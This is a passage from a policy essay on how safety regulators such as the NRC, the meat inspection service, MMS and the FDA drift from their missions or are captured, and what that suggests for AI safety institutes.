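In 1994 Michael Taylor, the new head of the inspection service, announced that it was illegal to sell raw minced beef containing O157:H7, the strain responsible for the disaster. Industry groups sued and lost. A theory of capture would not predict such a ban from an agency inside a farming department. That year Congress also gave food safety its own under secretary, which separated it from the department's marketing work but kept it within the department. A disaster with identifiable victims, and a leader willing to use it, seem to have mattered more than the agency's position.

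Two years later the department adopted a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A company lists the hazards that are reasonably likely in its process, finds the steps where it can control each one, and sets a measurable limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Employees record the measurements, and inspectors check the plan and the records. The government added its own tests for salmonella. Inspectors still examine every carcass because the 1906 law requires it.

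This was an improvement because it directed attention to dangers that people can't see. But a company can only control the hazards it has listed, and recording problems doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. At a Boar's Head meat factory in Virginia, inspectors recorded 69 violations in the year before August 2024, including mould, insects and dripping water. The plant stayed open until investigators linked it to a listeria outbreak that killed 10 people.

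Salmonella is a good test of whether the department's two roles still conflict. Infections with *E. coli* O157:H7 fell substantially in the years after Taylor's decision, but salmonella infections have hardly fallen in 25 years, and it is still generally legal to sell raw chicken that contains salmonella. Weak law is part of the reason, since a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the department couldn't close a beef plant merely for failing salmonella tests. In August 2024 the department proposed keeping the most contaminated raw poultry off the market, but it withdrew the plan in April 2025 after producers objected to the cost. A separate food agency might have done the same under the same president, but its officials wouldn't have shared a department with people responsible for promoting chicken sales.

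## What happened at nuclear regulators?

The first American nuclear regulator also had to promote the industry it regulated. Congress ended that arrangement in 1974 and made a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for safety. Critics have since accused the NRC both of giving in to the companies that run reactors and of regulating them too heavily, sometimes in the same decade. Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have acted mostly on the complaint that it regulates too heavily.

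### Promoter and regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging them and regulating their safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History*, the AEC aimed to protect the public without imposing rules strict enough to hold back the industry.

The two duties clashed almost at once. In 1956 the AEC's outside advisers said they had too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a new kind of reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The AEC's chairman had already agreed to appear at the ground-breaking, and the AEC granted the permit despite the advisers' concerns, as Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. In 1966 a fault in the cooling system melted two of the reactor's fuel assemblies, though no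 radiation escaped.

In the 1960s the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities wanted faster decisions and opponents wanted stricter ones, and each side could blame the AEC's other job, promoting nuclear power. The AEC had already moved its regulators into a separate building, and in 1973 it asked for the two jobs to be separated by law. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over regulation, and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

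### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Confusing instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation got out. President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it hadn't made safety its first concern. One of the NRC's own commissioners said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". When a safety problem affected many plants, staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the NRC's outside advisers asked for more study of unlikely accidents before Three Mile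 Island's second reactor opened. Staff called that a generic issue, and the NRC licensed the reactor two years later.

The NRC's categories failed in the case of the valve that stuck open. Staff gave strict review only to equipment that counted as "safety-related". The valve didn't count because operators could close a second valve behind it, and the second valve didn't count because it had the first one in front of it.

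There had also been a warning in September 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made much the same mistake with their emergency cooling, without serious harm. The NRC's published account described a faulty valve but left out what the operators had done. One inspector spent about five months trying to get colleagues to take the error seriously, then went directly to two of the commissioners and met with them a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

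Sympathy for the industry explains the rush to license, and it could have survived the 1974 split because many of the staff came from the AEC. But it doesn't explain the gap in the safety work very well. Engineers had studied the sudden break of a large pipe in great detail because they feared that accident most when they designed the plants. They paid much less attention to small faults that a confused operator could make worse. Wilson's theory of the core job seems to explain this better than capture does. An AI safety institute could make the same mistake by refining its tests for the most dramatic danger on its founding list.

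The Kemeny Commission recommended that a single administrator from outside the agency run the NRC. Carter kept the five-member commission but strengthened the chair's powers. The NRC put resident inspectors at every plant, set up an office to study operating data, and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

### The budget threat and the coloured indicators

By the 1990s the companies were complaining about NRC inspectors. In 1994 Towers Perrin, a consulting firm hired by several utilities, reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41% said the NRC had retaliated when they didn't go along with its requests. But *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

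Both complaints could be true, because officials who fear blame may well be fussy about paperwork, where they can point to a rule, and timid about closing a plant, where they have to defend a judgement. The NRC's inspector general found in 1997 that, after a scandal over safety at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the agency had enforced every rule strictly, which drew attention to matters of little importance.

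In July 1998 Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it concentrated on measurable results and serious risks. Staff later called this the agency's "near-death experience". Two years later the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which it still uses. Every quarter, companies report figures for each reactor, such as unplanned shutdowns, failures of backup equipment and coolant leaks. The NRC gives each figure a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. It also gives inspectors' findings a colour, based on how much the fault raises the risk of an accident. The NRC inspects plants with worse colours more often and can eventually close them.

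One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor with four in 8,000 hours scores 3.5, and any score above 3 is rated white.

White is rare, though. Congress's auditors reported in 2006 that fewer than 1% of more than 30,000 indicator results from the first five years were worse than green. Part of the reason is that officials had set the boundary so that roughly 95% of reactors would have been green in the late 1990s, and performance then improved. American plants ran a little over 60% of the time in the 1980s and were passing 90% by 2000. So many green results may be good news, but an indicator that almost never changes colour doesn't help inspectors decide where to look, and it covers only the kinds of trouble that people already knew how to count.

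Given Domenici's threat, self-preservation is an obvious but only partial explanation for the new system. The NRC was already developing a similar approach, and Longstreth and colleagues report that a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, praised the result.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In 2001, after workers found cracked tubes in the lid of one plant's reactor, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could wait. Cooling water that leaks from these reactors corrodes steel because it contains boric acid. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February.

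In March, workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's lid, where acid had eaten through about six inches of steel over several years. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which had begun to bulge and crack, was holding in the cooling water. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. One of the NRC's official goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies, so staff could consider that impact without favouring FirstEnergy. Bell also found that staff seemed to want absolute proof of danger before they would close a plant.

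The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all five commissioners in his *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one finding, that staff should have documented their reasons sooner, and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said the staff considered costs only after their experts had agreed unanimously that a short delay was safe. The cracks turned out to be of the type and size they had predicted, and they hadn't known about the hole when they made the decision.

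Meserve was right that Bell couldn't fairly judge the decision by a hole nobody had reported. But the GAO found that the staff's risk estimate was above the level the NRC normally accepted, and the GAO's consultants thought even that estimate was too low. The staff also took more than a year to publish their reasons. Even experts who all agree can be influenced by the cost of a shutdown, so Meserve's reply doesn't really refute Bell's main finding.

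The earlier failure to recognise the corrosion was probably worse than the six-week delay. Resident inspectors had seen acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors, and in 2000 one of them saw a photograph of the rust, but they didn't realise what these signs meant. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" throughout, including under the new oversight process, and so inspected the plant less. The leaks were too small to reach the threshold for the coolant leak indicator. FirstEnergy shares the blame. In 2006 it paid $28 million and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

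NRC staff had originally wanted the inspections and had prepared to force them, so Davis-Besse was not a simple case of capture. It is a better example of mission drift that began with political pressure, because the goal of reducing burdens had entered the NRC's plans soon after Domenici's threat. The NRC later trained inspectors to recognise corrosion and paid more attention to companies' attitudes to safety, but it rejected the GAO's advice to develop better ways of spotting decline early.

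### Fukushima

Japan had kept its main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent investigation, which was chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa and reported in July 2012.

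Kurokawa's commission called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's owner. Since 2006, the regulators and TEPCO had known that a tsunami above ground level could knock out all power at the plant. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave might reach 15.7 metres, well above the 10-metre ground around the reactors, but it didn't tell the regulator the figure until four days before the disaster. Japanese officials also knew that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had required American plants to prepare for losing large parts of their equipment after the attacks of September 2001, but they didn't pass these measures on to TEPCO.

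Of all these episodes, this is the strongest case of capture, because the industry lobby repeatedly fought new safety rules and the regulators gave way. Blame avoidance made it worse. Officials had assured the public for years that the plants were safe, so any major new rule would have amounted to admitting they weren't, and TEPCO feared that opponents would use such an admission in court. Kurokawa also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and conformity. Critics objected that blaming a culture excuses the individuals responsible, and American and British officials failed in similar ways without that culture.

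In September 2012 Japan replaced the old regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. It can make existing reactors meet new standards, and the law restricts its staff from moving back to the agencies that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it couldn't rule out an active fault under the reactor. Power companies complain that some of its reviews have taken more than ten years.

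### The case that the NRC was too cautious

A nuclear regulator can also protect itself by being slow because, as with drug approval, few people notice the harm done by blocking something useful. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. *Electricity Generation and Health* (Markandya and Wilkinson, 2007) estimated that European gas plants caused about 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour, mainly through air pollution. If needless caution delays a safe reactor by a year and a gas plant runs instead, about 22 people would die by that estimate. New American gas plants are probably cleaner, so the number would be lower there.

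In his order on the NRC, President Trump made the same argument, accusing the agency of "trying to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. According to the order, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, while the second, which was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took thirteen.

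The NRC's fees may have made delay easier, because it charges applicants by the hour for reviews and so the applicant pays for a slow one. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said getting its first design approved cost about $500 million. The NRC also requires plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already low. Critics say the last reductions cost more than the harm they prevent, though scientists disagree about whether very low doses cause harm.

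Devanney's *TMI Lessons* fairly criticises the reforms after Three Mile Island for rearranging the organisation chart without giving officials any reason to care about cheap, clean electricity.

The charge is weaker at explaining why America stopped building reactors. Utilities had almost stopped ordering them before Three Mile Island. When utilities showed interest again in the 2000s, the NRC hired about 900 more staff, and by 2010 it had applications for 28 reactors. Then a recession reduced demand for electricity, and cheap shale gas lowered its price. The NRC still licensed several of the reactors, but the companies chose not to build them. Delay can't have stopped projects that already had licences, although the cost of meeting the NRC's requirements might have.

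### A new mission statement

Congress addressed the complaint in the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 after large majorities in both parties supported it. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits to society. The commissioners approved the new wording in January 2025.

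| Old statement (2022) | New statement (2025) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "licenses and regulates" | "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" | Licensing and regulation become the means of enabling nuclear power |
| "civilian use of radioactive materials" | "civilian nuclear energy technologies and radioactive materials" | Nuclear energy gets its own mention |
| "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety" | "protects public health and safety" | The legal standard disappears from the statement, but not from the law |
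| "promote the common defense and security" | "advances the nation's common defense and security" | Almost none |
| "protect the environment" | "for the benefit of society and the environment" | Benefit replaces protection, and society is new |
| No equivalent | "efficient and reliable" | Speed and cost become part of the mission |

The biggest change in wording is that the new statement describes the NRC as protecting people *by enabling* the use of nuclear power, whereas under the old one it regulated in order to protect them. This is an odd way to describe a body that sometimes has to forbid that use. The commissioners chose the word "enabling" themselves, since the Act had only told them not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In the NRC's announcement (2025), the chairman, David Wright, said Congress wanted the agency to be "an enabler".

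The NRC's lawyers had concluded that its legal role would stay the same. *Mission Statement Update Options* (Ezell, Gamin et al., 2024) pointed out that the Act kept the laws separating regulation from promotion. An early draft of the provision would have added improving "the general welfare" to the mission, but Congress removed those words. The lawyers inferred that the NRC still couldn't weigh the wider benefits of nuclear power when deciding whether a reactor was safe.

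Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and told the agency to consider economic and national security benefits in licensing. He also ordered staff cuts, an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors and a wholesale revision of the agency's rules. NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025) describes the guidance that followed, which still puts safety first but tells staff to consider what can go right as well as what can go wrong. The NRC also promises new measures of how quickly staff work.

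### The White House takes control

Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. On 13 June 2025, the White House told him by email that his position was terminated. He called the dismissal illegal; whether it was depends on how far the law protects such officials from removal. Within weeks, the three remaining commissioners wrote that the NRC was in an "unprecedented position", but they endorsed the "bold new path" set by the president and Congress (Nuclear News, *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”*, 2025).

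*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how the administration controlled the agency in practice. Under another of Trump's orders, the NRC must send significant draft rules to the White House and may publish them only after the two agree. If they can't agree, the president decides. Energy Department officials also sit on a committee that steers the NRC's reforms. Three officials told Camacho that the agency now made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

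Wright told senators that an Energy Department lawyer had said the NRC would "rubber-stamp" reactors that the department or the Pentagon had approved. Wright said he had refused. Someone familiar with the meeting disputed this and said the lawyer had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

Supporters point to faster approvals. At the NRC's conference in March 2026, the new chairman, Ho Nieh, could list a reactor design approved two months early and a fuel factory licensed more than three months early. The head of an industry group said companies were getting through the process much faster, according to Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands*, and Senator Cynthia Lummis recalled that the NRC's attitude had once been to "say no to everything". Nieh has also defended the agency's autonomy, arguing in *‘Independence does not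 mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) that rising demand for power requires faster licensing.

Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, told Camacho that an agency can't be independent when others tell it how to do its job. Some supporters of reform also object to how it is being done. Judi Greenwald leads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for new reactors. She argues in *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026) that the country needs a faster NRC, but she has complained that White House review adds delay and gives experts less time to comment. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, for example, but the White House still had it the following February.

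The NRC also has fewer staff. One commissioner said in May 2026 that the agency had lost more than 500 employees, according to ANS's *NRC Chairman Nieh speaks at Energy Summit*. The agency asked for about 8% less money for 2027.

### The reforms in late 2026

Trump's order set a deadline of late 2026 for the new rules, and the NRC has started several dozen of them. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes the overhaul as perhaps the most important in a generation. A separate 339-page proposal would reduce reporting of minor events and relax control-room staffing requirements, according to *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026).

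Fewer changes are final. On 22 October the NRC finished what it called its first major change to reactor rules under the order. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that companies may now support a licence application with test results from Energy Department or military projects. They must still show that the commercial reactor meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences from the test version. A week later the NRC adopted a faster timetable for hearings where opponents challenge a licence, and in November it limited the work of its outside safety advisers to new designs and significant safety questions.

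In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh says none of this means "lowering the bar for safety". But when someone asked him in March what success would look like, he answered "Shovels in the ground", then added that companies should build safely, as ANS reported in *NRC commissioners talk reforms, roles at Day 1 of RIC 2026* (2026). New construction is much easier to count than accidents that didn't happen, and staff may notice that their chairman mentioned construction first.

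The change of mission was political redirection. Congress and Trump both acted openly, Congress by passing a law and Trump by issuing an order. White House review is harder to defend, because outsiders can't see which parts of a draft rule came from the NRC's engineers and which came from politicians. That also makes capture hard to identify. A president who wants more reactors and a company that wants to sell them will ask the regulator for many of the same things.

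Steve Burns, another former chair, told Camacho to watch what the NRC does with designs that the Energy Department or the military has already approved. If the NRC rejects one or demands expensive changes, that will be good evidence that its engineers still make their own judgements. A run of approvals would be harder to interpret, since the designs might simply be safe.

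## What do statistical studies and experiments add?

Most of what outsiders know about BSE, Flint and Davis-Besse comes from investigations that began after something had gone wrong. Case histories like these are good evidence of how a failure happened, but much weaker evidence of whether a feature of an agency, such as a second mission, makes failure more likely. To find that out, researchers have to compare many agencies, including successful ones, or run an experiment.

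### Why case histories mislead

Official inquiries are set up after something goes wrong, so they miss cases where the same conduct did no harm. Suppose a hundred regulators each dismiss a junior inspector's warning, and one of them then has a serious accident. The inquiry will blame the ignored warning without examining the other 99 agencies, which did the same thing and had no accident.

Conflicting missions illustrate the problem. The political scientist Christopher Carrigan studied 144 American federal agencies, 38 of which combined regulation with some other major job. If disasters struck those agencies at random, about a quarter of the inquiries would still involve a regulator with a second job, and could blame the disaster on that combination.

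Hindsight makes it harder to fairly judge people who ignored a warning. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended thought that ending had been more likely than those who weren't told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Accident investigators face the same difficulty because they also know the outcome. The inspector who warned colleagues before Three Mile Island was right, but to judge the colleagues who didn't listen, we would need to know how many equally earnest warnings they had received that weren't followed by an accident.

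The BSE inquiry tried to judge officials without hindsight, but even an inquiry that manages this can't make up for the missing successes.

### Regulators with more than one mission

In his dissertation *Structured to Fail?* (2012), which became his 2017 book, Carrigan used scores that the White House budget office gave to nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took the part of each score that measured whether a programme had met its goals and averaged these into a score out of 100 for each agency.

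| What the agency does | Agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Doesn't regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies that combined regulatory and non-regulatory work scored about 9.5 points lower than the others after Carrigan allowed for their funding and political leanings. They scored about 24% lower than pure regulators and 15% lower than non-regulators. The Cato Institute's review of the book gives these figures as 32% and 17%, but those are how much higher the other two groups scored.

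Regulatory programmes at mixed agencies scored almost the same as those agencies' other programmes, 49.0 against 48.2. This counts against the usual explanation, that a regulator with two jobs sacrifices safety to the more popular one, because the regulatory programmes should then have done worse. Carrigan also found from a staff survey that people at mixed agencies were less clear about how their work related to the agency's goals, but this accounted for only about 14% of the gap. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), attributes much of the trouble to programmes that require conflicting attitudes towards the same people, as when an agency has to help a company and also police it.

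There are good reasons to be careful with these scores. President George W. Bush's staff oversaw them, and agencies with more conservative reputations scored higher. A political difference like the one between the Labor and Interior Departments was associated with a gap of about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing missions. The scores also reward meeting stated goals, so an agency that had drifted into easy, countable work might have scored well. And politicians may give the hardest combinations of work to the same agencies, in which case the difficulty of the work would explain the low scores and splitting the agencies wouldn't help much.

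### The regulator behind Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, was responsible for the safety of offshore drilling. It also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their revenue. Critics thought this combination of roles explained the disaster. Strict safety rules would reduce drilling and therefore revenue, and the MMS could use some of its lease income to cover its own budget.

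Scandals at the agency seemed to confirm this. Investigators reported in 2008 that employees who sold the government's oil had accepted trips and meals from companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. But Carrigan pointed out that most of this happened in the revenue division, which was separate from the safety regulators (*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). In 2008 nearly three-quarters of the agency's business specialists worked in Colorado, while more than two-thirds of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana.

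Safety inspectors at the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had also accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events, though this apparently stopped in 2007. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

The MMS was itself created to fix earlier failures. Before 1982 the US Geological Survey collected the revenue, and its scientists were so bad at it that the government lost several hundred million dollars a year. The Survey also shared offshore work with the Bureau of Land Management, which caused delays and quarrels over who was responsible. James Watt, then interior secretary, put offshore leasing and safety in one division of the new agency, where one environmental study could inform decisions about both, and put revenue in another.

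Separating the divisions reduced conflict but made it harder to share information. In 2008, congressional auditors found that when companies corrected their production figures, the offshore staff didn't pass the corrections to the people checking payments. Some errors could therefore go unnoticed for years.

Carrigan concludes that collecting revenue had much less to do with the lax regulation than people believed. He is less reassuring about leasing, which, unlike revenue collection, shared a division with safety, but he mainly blames politicians and the public for wanting more drilling. Congress encouraged drilling with a 1995 law that cut payments on deepwater oil, and its hearings on the MMS mostly concerned revenue. This is a plausible case of an agency doing what its principals wanted, though it doesn't show that a separate safety agency would have given in to the same pressure.

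A month after the explosion, the government announced that it would split the MMS into three. The revenue division had moved by October 2010, but separating safety from leasing took another year because their work was so entangled. In the book version, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan warns of a cycle in which politicians combine missions to improve coordination, separate them after a scandal, and later combine them again.

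Putting safety in its own agency doesn't make the agency independent of politicians. In 2018, Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty compared competition authorities in different countries and found that those with more formal independence from politicians tended to have better-rated decisions. This is encouraging, but countries that protect their regulators may also run them better in other ways, which could explain the result.

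### Approving drugs against a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for faster reviews. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for urgent ones. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

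Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 whether the FDA's review deadlines had made reviewers careless. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, meaning that they left the market or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 3% of the others.

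The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the figures. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the study had put many drugs in the wrong group.

Carpenter published a correction in July. The revised rates were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The risk near a deadline was about three times as high, down from more than four times in the original study. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch". The percentages imply only about 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so four or five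 errors make a considerable difference to the rates.

A more basic objection is that a drug with worrying side effects raises more questions, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline arrives. Difficult drugs would then cluster at the deadline without the deadline making any of them more dangerous.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again using more drugs and several measures of safety. They found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that these drugs again had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush shortened the final discussions, when officials decide what a label should warn about. Officials had reason to hurry because a missed deadline is obvious and can cost the agency money, while the harm from a poor decision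 may take years to appear.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for these, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending itself, but in 2008 it had already been right about some of the errors.

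*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids part of the problem by comparing drugs by approval date. It found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that those drugs later cause more harm. A drug's side effects have little to do with whether its review ends in December, although officials may still choose which files to clear first. A shorter account of the research, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, Safety Problems*, estimates that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

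Deadlines probably make some decisions worse, but nobody has settled by how much. The FDA may still be right to keep them. Some patients lived because a good drug reached them 14 months sooner, and Carpenter and his colleagues accept that the benefits of speed might outweigh the harm.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may well lose the customer.

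The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The remaining factories kept the old system.

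Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

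The factories also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Because the factories were assigned to groups at random, this is strong evidence that the new system caused the reduction. But most parts of the system were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random re-checks might get a much smaller effect.

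### More inspections, little less pollution

The same four economists ran a related experiment on the regulator's own inspectors, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The rules required a minimum number of inspections, but the regulator was short of staff and many factories got fewer. The researchers gave a random half of 960 factories enough extra inspections to meet the minimum.

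The treated factories were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the rules, which is a success by the measures that agencies usually report. But their average pollution didn't fall significantly, and the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters or impose expensive penalties.

The economists explain this by how inspectors had used their discretion. Half of the factories normally got less than one visit a year, while the ones that inspectors expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for the worst cases, so extra visits chosen at random mostly went to factories that exceeded the limit by too little for the regulator to punish severely. Using a model of some 10,000 dealings between factories and the regulator, the economists estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced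 pollution three times as much as the same number chosen at random would have.

That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment itself. The inspectors also had poor information about pollution, and the economists thought better monitoring would have helped them. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants to prevent favouritism by giving officials a fixed schedule, because the schedule may stop them from using the judgement that made their visits useful.

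### How much of this applies to AI testing?

The evidence for the mechanisms in the older regulators' histories is very uneven, and so is its relevance to an AI safety institute.

| Mechanism | Best evidence | Relevance to an AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners soften reports for those they depend on | Randomised experiment | High, because companies control access to models |
| More inspections needn't mean less harm | Randomised experiment | High for counts of tests, lower for penalties |
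| One-sided complaints make officials lenient | Leaver's comparison of American states | Fairly high, because companies can complain about false alarms |
| Deadlines lower the quality of decisions | Disputed statistical studies | Moderate, because release dates limit testing time |
| Several missions lower performance | Correlation across agencies | Uncertain, because most institutes don't regulate |
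| Co-optation, ageing and neglect of work outside the core job | Mostly case histories | Plausible but untested |

Gujarat's auditors resemble an AI safety institute more than the state regulator does, because they measured and reported but couldn't punish anybody. They relied on the firms they audited for fees, much as an institute relies on AI companies for access, and either can lose that support by reporting bad news. The experiment is therefore a good reason to expect that an institute would report more frankly if companies couldn't withdraw their models.

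The Gujarat experiment is a much weaker reason to expect that honest reports will make AI companies behave better. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution when the reports became honest because the regulator reading them could close the factories. The British and American institutes send their reports to companies and ministers. An accurate report on a dangerous model might change nothing unless someone with power over the company decided to act on it.

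Discretion may also help AI testers less than it helped inspectors in Gujarat, who could guess which factories were dirty because they had seen dirty factories before. AI testers could use similar experience to find familiar dangers, but experience is less help with a danger that nobody has seen.

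## Have AI safety institutes already moved away from their founding missions?

Both of the leading institutes have changed since 2023, mostly because politicians redirected them. British ministers openly narrowed their institute's remit in 2025, but its staff have kept publishing warnings, including an account of their own mistakes. American officials renamed their institute twice, removed a director after four days and stopped staff from publishing findings about particular models. Self-preservation is hard to rule out as another cause, because so much of the institutes' work is confidential.

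### A new name and a new emphasis in Washington

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint was odd because the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Lutnick kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry. He also gave it the new jobs of assessing foreign AI systems and helping to protect American companies from burdensome rules abroad.

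This was redirection, and it was fairly open. Lutnick announced the change and gave a reason, but outsiders couldn't check it, and he didn't say who would watch any risks the institute neglected as a result. The second new job, defending American AI companies against foreign regulators, is more worrying because it gives officials a reason not to publicise those companies' faults. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar reason to keep quiet about reactors' faults when it was promoting them.

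Some of the institute's best-known reports since then have been about Chinese models, including evaluations of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 and May 2026. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised this work for helping American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Politics may explain the emphasis. Another possible explanation is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so staff could study them and publish the results without a company's permission. An institute would also be blunter about open models than about closed ones if it were protecting its access to closed models, or simply keeping to its confidentiality agreements.

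### Directors removed and reports withheld

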